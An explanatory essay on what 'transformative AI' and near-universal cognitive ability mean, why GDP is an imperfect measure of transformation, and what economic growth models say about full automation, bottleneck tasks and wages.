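# Would AI that surpasses humans in nearly all cognitive domains transform the world, and which capabilities would it need?

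## What "transformative" and "nearly all cognitive domains" mean

Transformative artificial intelligence is AI that changes human life at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term refers to an effect on the world, while artificial general intelligence (AGI), which several AI companies are trying to build, refers to an ability. AGI matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, which is work that consists of handling information rather than moving or shaping physical things. Writers often treat the arrival of one as the arrival of the other, but this is correct only if the ability reliably produces the effect, which is disputed.

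Suppose someone builds a system that outperforms people in nearly every kind of mental work. That ability might not be sufficient to change the world on that scale, and it might not be necessary either. A system that outperformed every lawyer and engineer could still change little if it cost more to run than they do to employ, or if laboratory work and construction went no faster than before. Near-universal ability would be unnecessary if a system that was good only at scientific research could change the world as much.

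### Transformation as an effect

The usual definition comes from Holden Karnofsky, writing for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, began with the comparison to the two revolutions. He thought that it left a great deal of room for judgment, so he added a longer version, under which AI is transformative if it meets any one of these conditions:

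- It could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
- It could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or behind more than half of the world's wages, unaided and for roughly what it costs to employ people.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as surveillance or autonomous weapons might be if they became advanced enough.

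Only the condition about jobs and wages requires AI to have broad abilities across the economy. A research system would need all of the many skills that science in some field requires, but it could lack skills needed for other jobs, such as selling insurance. A surveillance system might need little beyond the ability to interpret huge amounts of data cheaply, though Karnofsky added that whether this would count as transformative depended on how events unfolded. He deliberately defined "transformative AI" more loosely than AGI to include AI whose impact comes from a few domains.

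This does not settle the question of necessity. A system meets the research condition or the surveillance condition only if a transition follows, and defining such a system is no evidence that a narrow one can exist. The jobs condition covers work, wages and cost but not their consequences, so it is a prediction that a system meeting it would change the world. Karnofsky hedged that prediction, writing that neither version of the definition strictly implies the other but that anything meeting the longer one would "quite likely" meet the shorter. Much of the argument about sufficiency is about how likely that is.

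Readers tended to underestimate how large a change he meant. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser attributed this partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The shift that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than anything else on the chart, including the effects of the Black Death, the two world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. In a footnote, Muehlhauser also distinguished between a change that is almost certain to happen and one that already has. He suggested that by 1810 the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been close to inevitable, even though most of it was still to come. AI could likewise be transformative in this sense years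 before any statistic showed it, so the claim would be hard to check when checking it would be most useful.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found "comparable to the industrial revolution" too vague and proposed three levels. Every level requires what they call practically irreversible change, meaning that no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. The levels differ in how many areas of life the change affects and how extreme it is. Narrowly transformative AI would change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI, the middle level, would change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Radically transformative AI would also change the long-run trends in measures of human progress and well-being, as only the agricultural and industrial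 revolutions have done.

Karnofsky and Muehlhauser therefore use "transformative" only for the top level of this scheme. Two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree over whether it is "transformative", because one means a change on the scale of electricity and the other means one on the scale of the end of subsistence farming.

Whether AI must surpass humans in nearly all cognitive domains to be transformative may also depend on the level of transformation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that existing AI, used more widely for surveillance or in drone swarms, could plausibly be narrowly transformative without further technical advances. They expected radical transformation to come from AI that could do the majority of economically relevant tasks or automate large parts of science. They did not think even this required a single humanlike mind, since many separate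 services might cover the tasks together. They also noted that there is no clear evidence that any single technology has ever produced a change of that size alone. Past changes that large came from clusters of technologies, though AI is arguably an underlying method that produces its own cluster.

### Transformation's supposed cause: definitions by ability

OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this definition into two requirements, breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to work without a person directing each step. The breadth requirement is weaker than it may sound, because "most" could mean 51%.

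Other definitions are stricter. METR's *AGI*, a short survey of definitions by a group that tests AI models, defines AGI as AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that last months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones. One is top-expert-dominating AI, which the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes as "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". This is about the closest definition in circulation to "surpasses humans in nearly all cognitive domains", and it is what "AGI" means in the charts of the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

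The looser uses of "AGI" carry almost no information about consequences. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Astra nearly completed ARC Prize's puzzle test in one setup, but ARC Prize responded that such a score does not prove AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had earlier declared AGI achieved, but R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that his working definition was an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, so AGI in that sense gives no reason to expect a second industrial revolution.

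### What "nearly all" leaves open

Even the careful definitions disagree on what they measure. The table sets three of them beside Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages.

| Definition | Work counted | How much of it | Human standard | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Economically valuable work | Most | "Humans" | None |
| METR | Non-physical work | The vast majority | Experts | None |
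| AI Futures Project | Remote jobs in the United States | 95% | Top experts | A cap on computing power |
| Karnofsky | All full-time jobs, worldwide | Over half of jobs or wages | Enough to do the tasks unaided | About the cost of employing people |

A task is a piece of work with a result of its own, such as drafting a contract or stacking a shelf, and a job is a bundle of tasks. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) counted everything people currently do for pay as human tasks. This rule is workable, but it omits unpaid work, such as bringing up one's own children, and work that nobody does yet because it is too expensive.

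Counting tasks can give a very different forecast from counting jobs. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans in every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. If jobs are only bundles of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Either the respondents answered carelessly or they thought an occupation involves more than its tasks.

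The share of tasks an AI can do depends on how the tasks are weighted. One way to weight them is by cost share, the fraction of total spending that goes to each task. If a clinic has ten tasks and spends 60% of its budget on one of them, surgery, a machine that does the other nine does 90% of the tasks by count but 40% by cost share. Karnofsky's "jobs or wages" has the same ambiguity, because the worst-paid half of the world's workers earn much less than half of its wages. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog complained that a definition with "virtually all" in it is useless until someone puts a number on "virtually". He compared it to predicting a spaceship that goes "almost" at the speed of light, where each extra percentage point is harder than the last. The figure of 95% of remote jobs partly resolves his complaint, but it doesn't measure how much the other 5% matter. They could matter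 more than their number suggests if they include work on which everything else depends.

The difficulty also depends heavily on which humans the AI is compared with, since matching the typical person in each job is far easier than matching the best. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI as performing essentially all cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and adds that no human has this type of intelligence. Only a large collection of experts would meet the standard. A system could fall well short of it and still replace most employees, which is one reason to doubt that large effects would begin only once AI meets it.

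Cost gets the least attention, though an employer has little reason to use a superior machine that costs ten times a salary. OpenAI's and METR's definitions set no limit on it. The AI Futures Project gives its hypothetical system the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The system must then be able to do any tenth of the jobs using half of the AI-relevant computing power in the United States. If computing needs grow in proportion to the number of jobs, a system that barely passed would need about five times the country's supply to do all of them at once. People would still be needed for most of the work on the day the system appeared, even though it would count as top-expert-dominating AI.

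Finally, the definitions differ on whether they include physical work. METR excludes it, and so does the AI Futures Project by counting only remote jobs, which also leaves out the mental part of hands-on jobs such as nursing. Karnofsky's condition includes physical work, but he expected that any system meeting the usual definitions of AGI or superintelligence would probably satisfy it. To do physical work, such a system would need robots that are good and cheap enough, which people or the AI itself would have to produce. METR's survey mentions this as a possible consequence of AGI, especially if AI speeds up robotics research, but not as part of the ability itself. By contrast, self-sufficient AI, meaning AI and machinery that could maintain and copy themselves with no people left, includes physical work by definition.

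### Why GDP is an imperfect measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is roughly the value of what an economy produces for sale in a year, and real GDP adjusts that value for price changes. Economists and AI forecasters commonly use real GDP growth to express how large a transformation would be. One definition in METR's survey equates AGI with world GDP growth of 10% a year.

Economists compute real growth as a weighted average. For consumption, *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) gives the formula g = Σ σᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good i and σᵢ is that good's share of spending. If a good takes 20% of spending and its quantity rises by 1%, it adds 0.2% to the total. A good on which people spend nothing adds nothing, however useful it is. Collis estimates that AI tools provide Americans with a benefit of $97 billion a year, based on 82.3 million users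 and a value of $98 a month each, while US revenue from the tools was about $7 billion in 2024. A Gulf Times column, *AI will not supercharge GDP growth*, argues that even a drug that gave everyone a hundred years of perfect health would count for almost nothing in world GDP if it were made in fully automated factories on cheap fusion power.

Trammell thinks statisticians could fix the problem of free goods by asking people how much money they would want in exchange for giving up each product, and adding the answers in. His deeper objection is that, even with perfect data, the weighted average works well only if everyone has the same tastes and spends the same proportions of income on each good at every level of wealth. In reality, the rich spend a smaller share of their income on food than the hungry do.

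He illustrates the trouble with an economy that produces only food, with output growing 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and performances grow 1% a year. People are better off, because they have music as well as all the food they would have had anyway. But food is now so abundant that more of it is worth little to them, so their spending shifts toward music. Once music takes half of all spending, measured growth is 3%. In the long run it falls to 1%, even though the invention made people better off.

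In the reverse case, an economy produces ever more of the goods it already has. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, give the example of Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously wealthy but died of an infection in 1836. More of the goods on sale that year would not have helped him.

Trammell still accepts that richer countries are nearly always better places to live than poorer ones, and that within one country the decades with higher GDP are nearly always the better ones. But he argues that neither pattern justifies using GDP to compare possible futures with different technologies, which is what a conditional question about AI requires. He thinks that general-purpose robots able to copy themselves could bring an explosion of prosperity without an explosion of GDP, or the reverse. Slow measured growth after such systems arrived would therefore not refute the claim that they had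 transformed the world, and very fast growth would not by itself show that people were much better off. He offers no single replacement for GDP. He would track energy consumption to measure how fast humanity is using up its resources, and he tentatively grants that GDP growth "might not be such a bad proxy" for how quickly the world feels as if it is changing.

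## Why automating all human work could make growth accelerate

The strongest argument that very capable AI would transform the world comes from models of economic growth. The argument is simplest if machines can do every task, including physical ones, which assumes more than superiority in nearly all cognitive domains. An economy can produce more of almost everything it uses except people. A company with money to invest can order more machines, but a new worker takes about two decades to raise, and spending more does little to speed that up. Once an AI system can do a job, however, its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow and spend what the copies earn on more computers.

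In a report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) argues that automating all human work would restart a process that drove growth for most of history. New ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, though the early figures are rough. The process stopped in about 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Since then, income per head in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year. If output could buy AI workers, growth would no longer depend on how many children people have.

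### Replacing labour with capital

Economists often write output as Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7, where K is capital (machines, buildings and computers), L is labour and A is the level of technology. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 23%, because the same workers have to run twice as many machines. An economy that only adds machines therefore gains less from each new one, until all its investment goes into replacing worn-out ones.

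If capital can do every task, Korinek and Suh (2024) show in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that output becomes Y = A(K + L). K is capital, including the computers and robots that do what people used to do, L is labor, and A is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of capital. People still add to output, but their number barely changes while capital keeps growing, so L soon hardly matters and output is effectively Y = AK.

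Suppose the economy invests a fraction i of its output and loses a fraction δ of its capital to wear each year. Capital then changes by iY − δK. Substituting AK for Y gives iAK − δK, and dividing by K gives the growth rate:

growth = iA − δ

Output is a fixed multiple, A, of capital, so the two grow at the same rate. With 20% investment and 5% depreciation, an A of 0.4 gives growth of 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year, which is about as fast as the world economy grows now. An A of 1 gives 15%, which doubles output every five years instead of every 23. Machines do all the work in both cases, but a dollar of yearly output takes $2.50 of capital in the first and $1 in the second, so full automation brings fast growth only if the machines are cheap relative to what they produce.

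Growth doesn't accelerate in either case. An economy growing at 15% keeps growing at 15% as long as i, A and δ stay the same. The investment rate could rise for a while, but it can't exceed 100%, so lasting acceleration requires A to keep rising. "Explosive growth" doesn't necessarily mean accelerating growth, because Davidson and others use the term for any growth above 30% a year. In the example, growth would reach 30% with an A of 1.75, or with an A of 1 and 35% of output invested.

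In Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation, output per unit of capital (A) is 0.5, depreciation is 10%, and growth settles at 18% a year. That growth rate depends on how much people save. Households in the model save heavily because the return on capital is high, and the formula for their saving implies a rate of 56% of output. If they saved 20%, the economy would not grow.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether replacing human workers with AI could alone push growth past 30%, with technology frozen. In their model, it does if building an AI system that does one person's work costs less than i^(10/7) × $150,000, where i is the share of output the economy invests. When that share is 20%, the threshold is about $15,000. They estimated that the actual cost is also about $15,000, assuming that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations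 a second and using computing prices at the time they wrote.

That result is very sensitive to its assumptions. If the figure for the brain is 10^16, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, cites estimates from 10^16 to 10^18. Erdil and Besiroglu left out the cost of robots, which they put at around $100,000 for a current industrial model. If every AI worker needed one, the required investment rate would be over 80%. But they cite evidence that the price of computing halves roughly every two and a half years, and they see no reason why software should need as much computing as a brain. They do not strongly endorse the calculation.

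It also matters who would consume the extra output. When population and output both double, output per person stays the same. AI workers wouldn't buy consumer goods, so the extra output would have to go to the same number of people, who may not want a hundred times as much of what they already have. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes explosive growth much harder if AI can't speed up research. They reply that raising everyone to the living standard of their country's wealthiest residents would multiply GDP many times over without new technology.

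### Spending output on research

An economy can also spend output on research, which raises A. When A rises, the same capital produces more output, which leaves more to spend on both machines and research. This already happens, but today's researchers are people, and their number doesn't rise in step with output. If AI systems could do the research, the number of researchers would rise in step with output.

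Working against this is the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu represent both forces with two equations:

Y = A × K^β

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ × A^(−φ)

R is the amount of research. The exponent β measures how strongly output responds to capital, and it equals 1 in the replacement model above. A higher λ means that extra research effort is more productive, and a higher φ means that each advance makes the next one harder. Growth accelerates if

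λ/φ + β > 1

Suppose capital and research both double. The doubled research eventually multiplies A by 2^(λ/φ). Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate λ/φ at about 0.32 for the US economy, so A rises by about 25%. If β is 1, the doubled capital doubles output and the better technology raises it by another 25%, to 2.5 times the original. Output has grown by more than the inputs, so the economy can more than double its inputs the next time. If β is 0.68, output only doubles, matching the growth in inputs, so growth doesn't accelerate.

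When the condition holds, each doubling of output takes less time than the one before. If the first took ten years and each later one took 80% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into 50 years. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, three economists who modelled AI as a continuation of earlier automation, call infinite output in finite time a "type II singularity". Korinek and Suh show that it follows in their own model once

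Γ / [(1 − Φ)(1 − θ)] > 1

where Γ and Φ are the shares of tasks that machines can do in research and in production, and θ measures how much past discoveries help with new ones. This is the same condition as Erdil and Besiroglu's in different symbols, with Γ for λ, Φ for β and 1 − θ for φ. It implies that an explosion could start before automation was complete, though only on the assumption that plenty of one task makes up fairly easily for a shortage of another. Aghion and his co-authors also found cases in which automation is nearly complete and growth stays limited, because a few essential tasks hold everything else back.

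Real output can't become infinite, and Davidson lists the models' implication that it would as one objection to them. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that some resource must eventually run short. The equations are better read as showing that growth would keep accelerating until it hit a limit they leave out.

The estimate of 0.32 comes from research done by people and may not apply to research done by AI. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour, while worldwide research effort is growing by less than 5% a year. The paper predicts that the resulting speed-up will be uneven, with mathematics and computer science moving much faster than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. Fully automated industry could build more laboratories, but this would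 not shorten a drug trial that follows patients for five years.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) calls Davidson's and Erdil and Besiroglu's reports useful thought experiments with limited methods. Erdil and Besiroglu concede much of this, since they apply growth models to conditions in which nobody has been able to test them. They also give some weight to rival theories that attribute economic growth more to institutions than to the number of people having ideas. They still see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100.

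### Work and wages after full automation

Restrepo likewise assumes that AI can do all work if it has enough computing power, but in his model growth never explodes. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand if output is to keep growing, because otherwise the value of each extra unit of it rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, scientific research and national defence. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows and still not become extremely valuable. He suggests crafts, hospitality, judicial work and possibly academic economics as examples.

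As computing power grows, machines take on all the bottleneck work. If people kept one bottleneck task to themselves, growth everywhere else would make the fixed amount they could do more and more valuable, until automating it was worth almost any amount of computing. Some supplementary work may stay with people, because there are enough of them willing to do it cheaply that replacing them isn't worth the computing power. Output then approaches

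Y = A(Q + H) + N

where Q is total computing power, H is human labour measured by the computing power needed to replace it, and N is what people produce in supplementary work that machines have not taken over. Only Q can grow without limit, so in the long run output grows as fast as computing power does.

Nobody in this economy would pay a worker more than it costs to have a computer do the same job. Wages stay above zero, since computing is never free, but they stop rising with output, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Restrepo argues that total wages still can't fall below their old level, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produce today. He notes that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with automated firms for land or other scarce resources.

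In Restrepo's model, automating science raises the growth rate but doesn't make it keep rising, because he takes the growth of computing power as given. He has in mind something like Moore's law, the historical tendency of chips to double in performance about every two years. If ideas are as hard to find as Bloom and colleagues estimate, output would grow about 1.3 times as fast as computing power. Restrepo writes that an explosion in growth would need an exploding amount of computing power. Erdil and Besiroglu instead assume that the economy buys computers with its output, so a richer economy builds them faster. Both models assume that AI can do all the work, so they differ on whether chip factories and power stations can expand as fast as the money available to build them.

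The economy Restrepo describes would arguably be transformed even if it grew at a steady rate. He observes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas after full automation nobody would miss them. Wages have been most people's main source of income, and they would become a negligible share of the economy's output.

Korinek and Suh ask whether automation would ever be complete. They rank tasks by complexity, which they interpret as the amount of computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that the maximum complexity machines can handle rises exponentially. A human brain has finite computing capacity, so there may be a limit to how complex human work can get. If so, machines eventually reach that limit, and wages collapse to what capital earns for the same work, however much people save. If there is no limit, some tasks always remain for people,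 and the outcome depends on how many of them are very hard. Wages can rise forever if there are enough hard tasks, but otherwise automation outpaces the accumulation of capital and wages still collapse.

In their simulations, when machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year without ever finishing, output grows at about 2% a year, much as it has for the past century. When machines take over every task within 20 years, growth reaches the 18% mentioned above. In a mixed case, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves many hard ones. Wages collapse at first, then start to recover around the ninth year, once capital is plentiful enough to make labour scarce again.

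### Models that include the cost of building AI

In Korinek and Suh's model, the ability to automate improves on a fixed schedule. In *GATE* (2025), a simulation built by the research group Epoch AI, the improvement depends on investment in chips, data centres and better algorithms. This investment determines how much computing is available for training and running AI systems, which determines how many tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available for each. The resulting output pays for the next round of investment.

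*GATE* also includes several things that could slow growth. Adding chips or factories quickly costs more than adding them slowly, investors may be unsure whether more computing will pay off, and users can add a resource, such as land, that no investment can increase. The model is mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter. It doesn't separate physical from mental tasks or account for shortages of training data, and it has an idealised planner choose investment for everyone's benefit, all of which could make its projected growth too fast. It also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which could make projected growth too slow.

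*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which firms produce data as a by-product of their work, and that data makes AI better at the same tasks and sometimes at related ones. If the stock of capital is fixed, automation is very slow in the long run, because some tasks remain cheaper to do with people. If the economy can also accumulate capital, growth explodes in finite time, even if extra data brings steeply diminishing returns. Long-run wages stagnate because workers generate the data used to train the AI that replaces them.

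### Objections and replies

Land, energy and raw materials may become the scarce inputs if machines replace labour. Korinek and Suh simulated an economy in which a fixed resource accounts for 10% of output. Growth eventually stops, and wages peak after about ten years, but the simulation leaves out research. With a 10% share for fixed resources, β is 0.9, well above the 0.68 required for growth to accelerate in Erdil and Besiroglu's analysis. Fixed resources would need a share of about a third to prevent acceleration. Their share could rise that far, because a resource that is hard to replace takes a growing share of spending as it becomes scarcer.

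Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate how far away the physical limits are. The Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the Sun as people use, and only about 1.5% of habitable land is built up. They estimate that output could grow roughly a hundredfold even with no gains in efficiency. At 30% a year that would take less than 18 years, so explosive growth could start before these limits stopped it. Building factories that fast would also be difficult. The best precedent Erdil and Besiroglu give is China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached 15% at its peak, while adopting many technologies that richer countries already had.

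Governments might also forbid the transition. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is more likely to delay explosive growth than to stop it, because the gains would be enormous and a ban would become harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper to train each year. They point to England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution. Smugglers defeated the bans, and by the 1840s the government had given up. However, England was trying to keep other countries from using machines that it used itself, so its failure is weaker evidence about whether governments could restrict AI at home.

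Voters might also support them. Korinek and Suh calculate that slowing automation to the pace that is best for wages would produce lasting wage growth instead of a wage collapse. The lost output would be small at first but would eventually approach everything the economy could have produced. Someone who lives on wages and owns no capital could reasonably accept that trade.

Another objection is that people will go on wanting other people as therapists, priests or judges. Restrepo replies that enough computing power could make up for a missing human touch. He asks whether anyone would refuse a sick child a far better diagnosis because a machine had made it. Korinek and Suh think that "nostalgic jobs" could survive long after machines can do them, but that keeping human judges would become hard to defend if AI judges were clearly fairer. The preference for humans may well last longer in live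 music than in medicine. In Restrepo's terms, live performance is probably supplementary work, so keeping it human would not hold back the rest of the economy. But if people spent a growing share of their income on it, it could still hold back GDP, as in Trammell's example of the string quartet.

The remaining objection is that US income per head has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, cars and computers. Davidson found that every expert in a survey about growth up to 2100 thought it at least 90% likely that the average would stay below 5% a year, though the survey didn't prompt them to consider advanced AI. He replies that none of those earlier technologies could replace labour in general, so none of them allowed extra output to be turned into more workers. He also doesn't assume that growth will stay steady by default. Over the past 80 years,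 it has taken an exponentially growing number of researchers just to keep growth constant. As population growth slows, the supply of new researchers will probably slow too, and the same theory that predicts an explosion with AI predicts that growth will decline without it.

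## How much the remaining human tasks hold back the economy

If machines could do all the work, an economy could grow as fast as it could build more machines. But AI that surpassed people in nearly all cognitive domains would still leave them the remaining cognitive tasks, and most physical work too unless robots also improved. Even a small amount of remaining human work could limit the whole economy if everything else depends on it.

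Economists call a task like this a weak link. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the idea partly to the 1986 Challenger disaster, when cold weather made the space shuttle's rubber O-rings brittle, they leaked, and the shuttle exploded. Better engines would not have saved it. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives another example. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide which matrix to invert even though the computer can invert it almost instantly.

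### The value of unlimited machine work

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. When σ is above 1, an economy short of one kind of work can use more of another instead. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and a shortage of one limits output however abundant the others become.

The value of σ also determines whether the share of spending on something grows or shrinks when it becomes cheap. Food behaved like a task with σ below 1. Farming once made up most of the economy in many countries, but it shrank to 1–2% of US output after machines made food cheap, because people wanted only so much food. Textiles in industrial Britain behaved like a task with σ above 1. When cloth became cheap, people bought so much more of it that the industry's share of the economy grew.

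Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, worked out how much an economy would gain if machines could do some of its tasks in unlimited amounts. The derivation in Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, starts by dividing all tasks into two groups. M is the amount of work done in the group that machines take over, H is the amount done in the rest, and a and b are fixed weights. Output Y is then given by

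Y^(−k) = a × M^(−k) + b × H^(−k), where k = (1 − σ)/σ

In a competitive market, each term's fraction of the right-hand side equals the share of total spending that goes to that group. If the first group has a cost share of s, its term is s of the total and the other term is 1 − s. When M becomes infinite, the first term falls to zero, because k is positive whenever σ is below 1. The right-hand side shrinks to 1 − s of what it was, and solving for output gives

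gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, and tasks combine like steps that one person does in sequence. If a printer spends 2 of every 100 minutes on typesetting, instant typesetting lets her finish 100 minutes of work in 98, a gain of about 2%. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so free and unlimited software would also raise GDP by about 2%.

For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti note that labour receives about two thirds of GDP and suppose that half of this pays for tasks that someone could do remotely with a computer, so s is one third. The table shows how many times larger the economy would become for these two cases and for two larger shares.

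| Tasks that machines do without limit | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | 1.007 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (s = 1/3) | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of all work | 2.7 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 99% of all work | 4.6 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. With that value, unlimited cognitive work would make the economy 19% larger (their paper prints 18%). US income per head grows that much in about nine years at its usual 2% a year. If machines did 95% of all work, the gain would equal about 65 years of ordinary growth, and if they did 99%, about a century. To make the economy ten times larger, machines would need to take over about 99.5% of work, measured by cost, if σ is 0.3, but only 90% if σ is 0.5.

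Jones has published a similar calculation in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Conversable Economist, a blog by that journal's managing editor, reports that replacing all cognitive labour also raises GDP by 19% in this calculation, but that it assumes cognitive labour accounts for half of all inputs. The formula gives a gain of 19% if σ is 0.2 and 35% if σ is 0.3.

These gains raise the level of output once, and the formula holds everything else fixed, including technology and the number of people doing the remaining tasks. In practice, many of the people whom AI replaced would look for other work. If all of them moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the 19% gain would become about 48%. Building more machines and workplaces for them would raise output further.

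### Simulating the next century

Machines will probably take over more tasks, so the speed of automation matters as well as its value. To estimate that speed, Jones and Tonetti looked at where past growth in total factor productivity came from. This growth is the part of output growth that extra workers and capital don't account for. In American private business, it was 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023.

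Official statistics don't record what share of tasks machines did in each decade, so one study used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each task at ten-year intervals. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

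Jones and Tonetti also assumed that machines tend to take over the tasks where human labour is most expensive. They justified this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people is often easy for machines, and vice versa. Evolution improved human vision and dexterity over millions of years, but not human chess.

On these assumptions, people have hardly improved at the tasks they still do themselves. A graduate today is probably not much better than a graduate in 1950 at writing an essay or inverting a matrix without a computer. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If machines had kept improving but had never moved beyond the tasks they already did in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth would have been lost. The calculation assumes a σ of 0.3, so it can't serve as evidence for that value.

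Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future. In their model, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They ran it with machines across the economy improving either at the rate seen in private business or at the rate seen in the computer industry, where machines have improved at least 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. For each rate, they tried three assumptions about the last tasks: machines eventually take over all of them, people keep 3% forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

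At the slower speed, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. The assumption about the last tasks makes almost no difference for 75 years, but an enormous difference after that. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes and all income goes to the owners of capital. If people keep 3% of tasks, growth falls towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve, and nearly all income goes to workers because their labour is the only thing still scarce. If the human share keeps shrinking without reaching zero, growth eventually approaches 19% a year, but very slowly.

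At the faster speed, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people keep some essential tasks. This simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the historical rate, so it already differs from the actual economy. In an updated version, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere" in slides from May 2026, growth reaches 13%. Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, though he adds that weak links could bring AI's harms sooner even as they delay its benefits.

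Jones and Tonetti's numbers are preliminary. Their January 2026 draft put income in 2060 at 19% above trend, and the March draft reduced this to 13%. The weakest part is the use of ChatGPT to estimate the rate of automation, which the January draft called the key "weak link" in the results. If the true rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

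The long-run forecast is just as sensitive. When the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, Jones and Tonetti find that growth explodes if roughly

(p + x/(1 − σ)) / g > 1

where p is the yearly improvement in people's productivity at a given task, x is the yearly rate of automation and g is the initial growth rate of output. For private business this comes to (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1, and for the computer industry it is about 2. Private business is almost exactly at the threshold. A modest error in ChatGPT's estimate could therefore decide whether growth eventually explodes or settles at a steady rate.

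### A much larger estimate

In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett concluded that if AI could do all remote work and nothing else, US output would at least double and would probably grow more than tenfold.

Barnett had the language model GPT-4o classify every task in the US Labor Department's database of occupations, and it labelled 34% of them as remote. He compared this with an earlier study by Dingel and Neiman, which found that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home and that those jobs paid 46% of all wages. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, so 46% of wages is about 31% of GDP. That is close to the one third that Jones and Tonetti assume, so they and Barnett hardly disagree about how much work AI would take over.

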